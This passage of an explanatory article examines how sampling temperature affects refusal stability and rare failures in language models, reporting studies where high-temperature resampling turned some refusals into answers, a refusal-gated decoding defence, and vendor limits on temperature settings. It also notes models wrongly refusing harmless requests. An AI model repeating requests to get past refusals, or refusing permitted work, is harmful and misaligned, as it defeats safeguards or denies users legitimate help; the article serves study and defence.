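Larsen also calculated how reliable a single test is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply agreed with the majority of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Using three replies at temperature 1 raised agreement to 94.8%. Because the single reply was one of the five, its agreement with a fresh set would probably be somewhat lower.

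The models complied least at temperature 1, fully complying with 3.0% of the requests, so the results above don't show that they did more harm at higher temperatures. Larsen cautions that compliance may have been lowest there because more of the replies were incoherent.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should answer. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each at temperature 2, with cut-off rules that kept the text mostly coherent. On average, 91.9% of the refusals survived, but between 14.5% and 38% of the refused prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

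The two results are compatible because Howard and colleagues looked only at prompts that the model had refused, so noise could only turn refusals into answers. Larsen counted all requests, so changes in one direction could offset changes in the other. An average over all requests can therefore hide the failures that an opponent could exploit by repeating a request.

Such an opponent won't succeed equally often on every prompt. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each try, 57% of them would lose it at least once in ten tries. The observed share is much lower, which suggests that the failures cluster on particular prompts, as they did in Larsen's data. A lost refusal also doesn't always lead to harm, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and some of the new replies may have been too.

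### Fixing the decision and randomizing the wording

Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep refusals stable while leaving the rest of the model's output random:

1. The model starts a greedy reply, and after each token a program checks whether the text could still be the beginning of a known type of refusal.
2. As soon as it couldn't, the program throws the greedy text away, and the model writes a new reply at the high temperature.
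3. If the text still fits at the end, the program returns the greedy refusal.

This raised the share of surviving refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added only about 2 to 4% to the typical waiting time for other prompts. A few tokens are enough because refusals are uniform. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I".

The model also seems to settle on a refusal before it writes any of those words. A simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. At temperature 2, however, 43% of Qwen2.5's sampled replies to prompts it had refused departed from the greedy wording within four tokens. Many were still refusals, worded differently, but a changed opening may lead the model to answer.

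The method treats the decision and the wording separately, which no single temperature can do. But it keeps the greedy decision even when that decision is wrong. It doesn't help with harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding, and a user whose harmless request the model wrongly refuses can't get a different result by asking again.

These experiments are a limited guide to the strongest models. The models tested were all small enough to run on a few chips, their replies were short, and they had no tools. Few people run a model at temperature 2, and most people can't do so with the newest commercial models.

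### Who controls the setting

Developers used to set the temperature of commercial models themselves, but Anthropic ended this with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and later models, including Claude Opus 5, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a fixed number of tokens to keep) to anything but the default, as does Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, and notes that temperature zero, which some developers used for repeatability, "never guaranteed identical outputs".

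Google made a similar change in July 2026 with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. For now these models ignore the settings, but later generations will return an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the model's default temperature as 1. Google advises developers who want more consistent behaviour to write explicit rules into the system instruction. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists the temperature of Kimi K2.6 as fixed, although users can change it on the company's older models.

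OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings unless they have switched reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their temperature can't be set, but developers can switch reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The restriction predates GPT-6. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepted only the default temperature of 1.

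None of the companies' guides explains the restriction, so the reasons given here are guesses. Preventing loops at low temperatures and gibberish at high ones would be reason enough. A company may also want customers to use a model under the conditions in which it was trained and tested.

Ignoring a temperature setting is riskier than rejecting it, because the user gets no warning. A program written for an older Gemini model may set the temperature to zero so that it classifies documents the same way every time. After an upgrade to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the program runs at the default temperature instead. If the program is used as a judge in a safety test, some of its verdicts may now change from one run to the next.

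People who download a model's weights can still choose any temperature, cut-off rule and order of operations. The developer's safety tests cover only a few of those combinations. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing only the sampling settings produced many more harmful answers from open models.

### How much temperature matters for alignment

Temperature has its largest proportional effect on rare failures. The agent in the earlier example makes a disastrous mistake once in a million uses, which causes ten disasters a day. Suppose that this is its rate at temperature 1, and that each mistake comes from picking one bad token when a safe token has nearly all the rest of the probability. At 0.7, the probability falls to about 1 in 370 million, or one disaster every five weeks. At 1.3, it rises to about 1 in 41,000, or 240 disasters a day. Anyone who raises the temperature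 to get livelier prose therefore also raises the risk of such disasters.

Developers have reason to test a model at the temperature people will use. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time at temperature 1 but its greedy answer is safe, a developer who tests it with greedy decoding can repeat the test a thousand times and never see the harmful answer.

After an accident, investigators may also want to replay what an agent did. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that they can, because a reply may still depend on which other requests the server processed in the same batch. Temperature zero isn't necessary either, since a server without this batch dependence can reproduce even a randomly sampled reply if it has stored the seed. The seed must then stay secret from anyone who could gain by predicting the agent.

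Temperature could affect whether copies of a model fail together. If 1,000 copies receive the same input and each has a 1% chance of sampling a bad action, about ten will take it. Under greedy decoding, nearly all the copies choose the same action, so either almost all of them take the bad action or almost none do.

The opposing view is that training matters far more than temperature. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that sampling reproduces the distribution a model has learned only at temperature 1, unless that distribution is uniform or makes one outcome certain. At this default setting, users therefore get the distribution that training produced. Lowering the temperature doesn't correct a bad distribution. If a model's choice comes down to one token and the bad option is the most likely, a lower temperature makes it more likely, and greedy decoding makes it certain. Unlike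 a quantilizer, greedy decoding has no limit on how far it can raise an action's probability.

Temperature is also an unreliable way to make an agent unpredictable. In Foster's matching-pennies tests, raising it could move a model further from the correct odds, whereas a random-number tool usually helped. The ordinary temperature setting doesn't guarantee variety either, since separate copies of a model without the tool mostly made the same choice after reasoning.

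If the choice of temperature matters a lot for alignment, a model's rate of bad behaviour should change substantially across the temperatures people use, and tests at one temperature should miss failures that occur at another. If it matters little, the rate should vary much more between models than across temperatures for any one model, and failures should persist at every temperature.

Larsen's averages favour the second view. Overall refusal rates ranged from 78.5% for Gemma 3 to 92.5% for Qwen 3, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the average share of replies with the most common label only from 97.7% to 94.2%. But the average share of requests with mixed labels rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, which favours the first view. Temperature between 0 and 1 therefore probably matters little to a developer comparing two models, but matters more to someone who needs the model to refuse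 a particular request every time.

Neither Larsen nor Howard and colleagues measured failures as rare as one in a million, where the effect should be largest. Measuring them would take a very large number of runs at several temperatures, preferably by agents on long tasks, with a count of harmful actions instead of refusals. Outside researchers can do this with open models, but only the developers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra can do it with those models, because nobody else can change the temperature.
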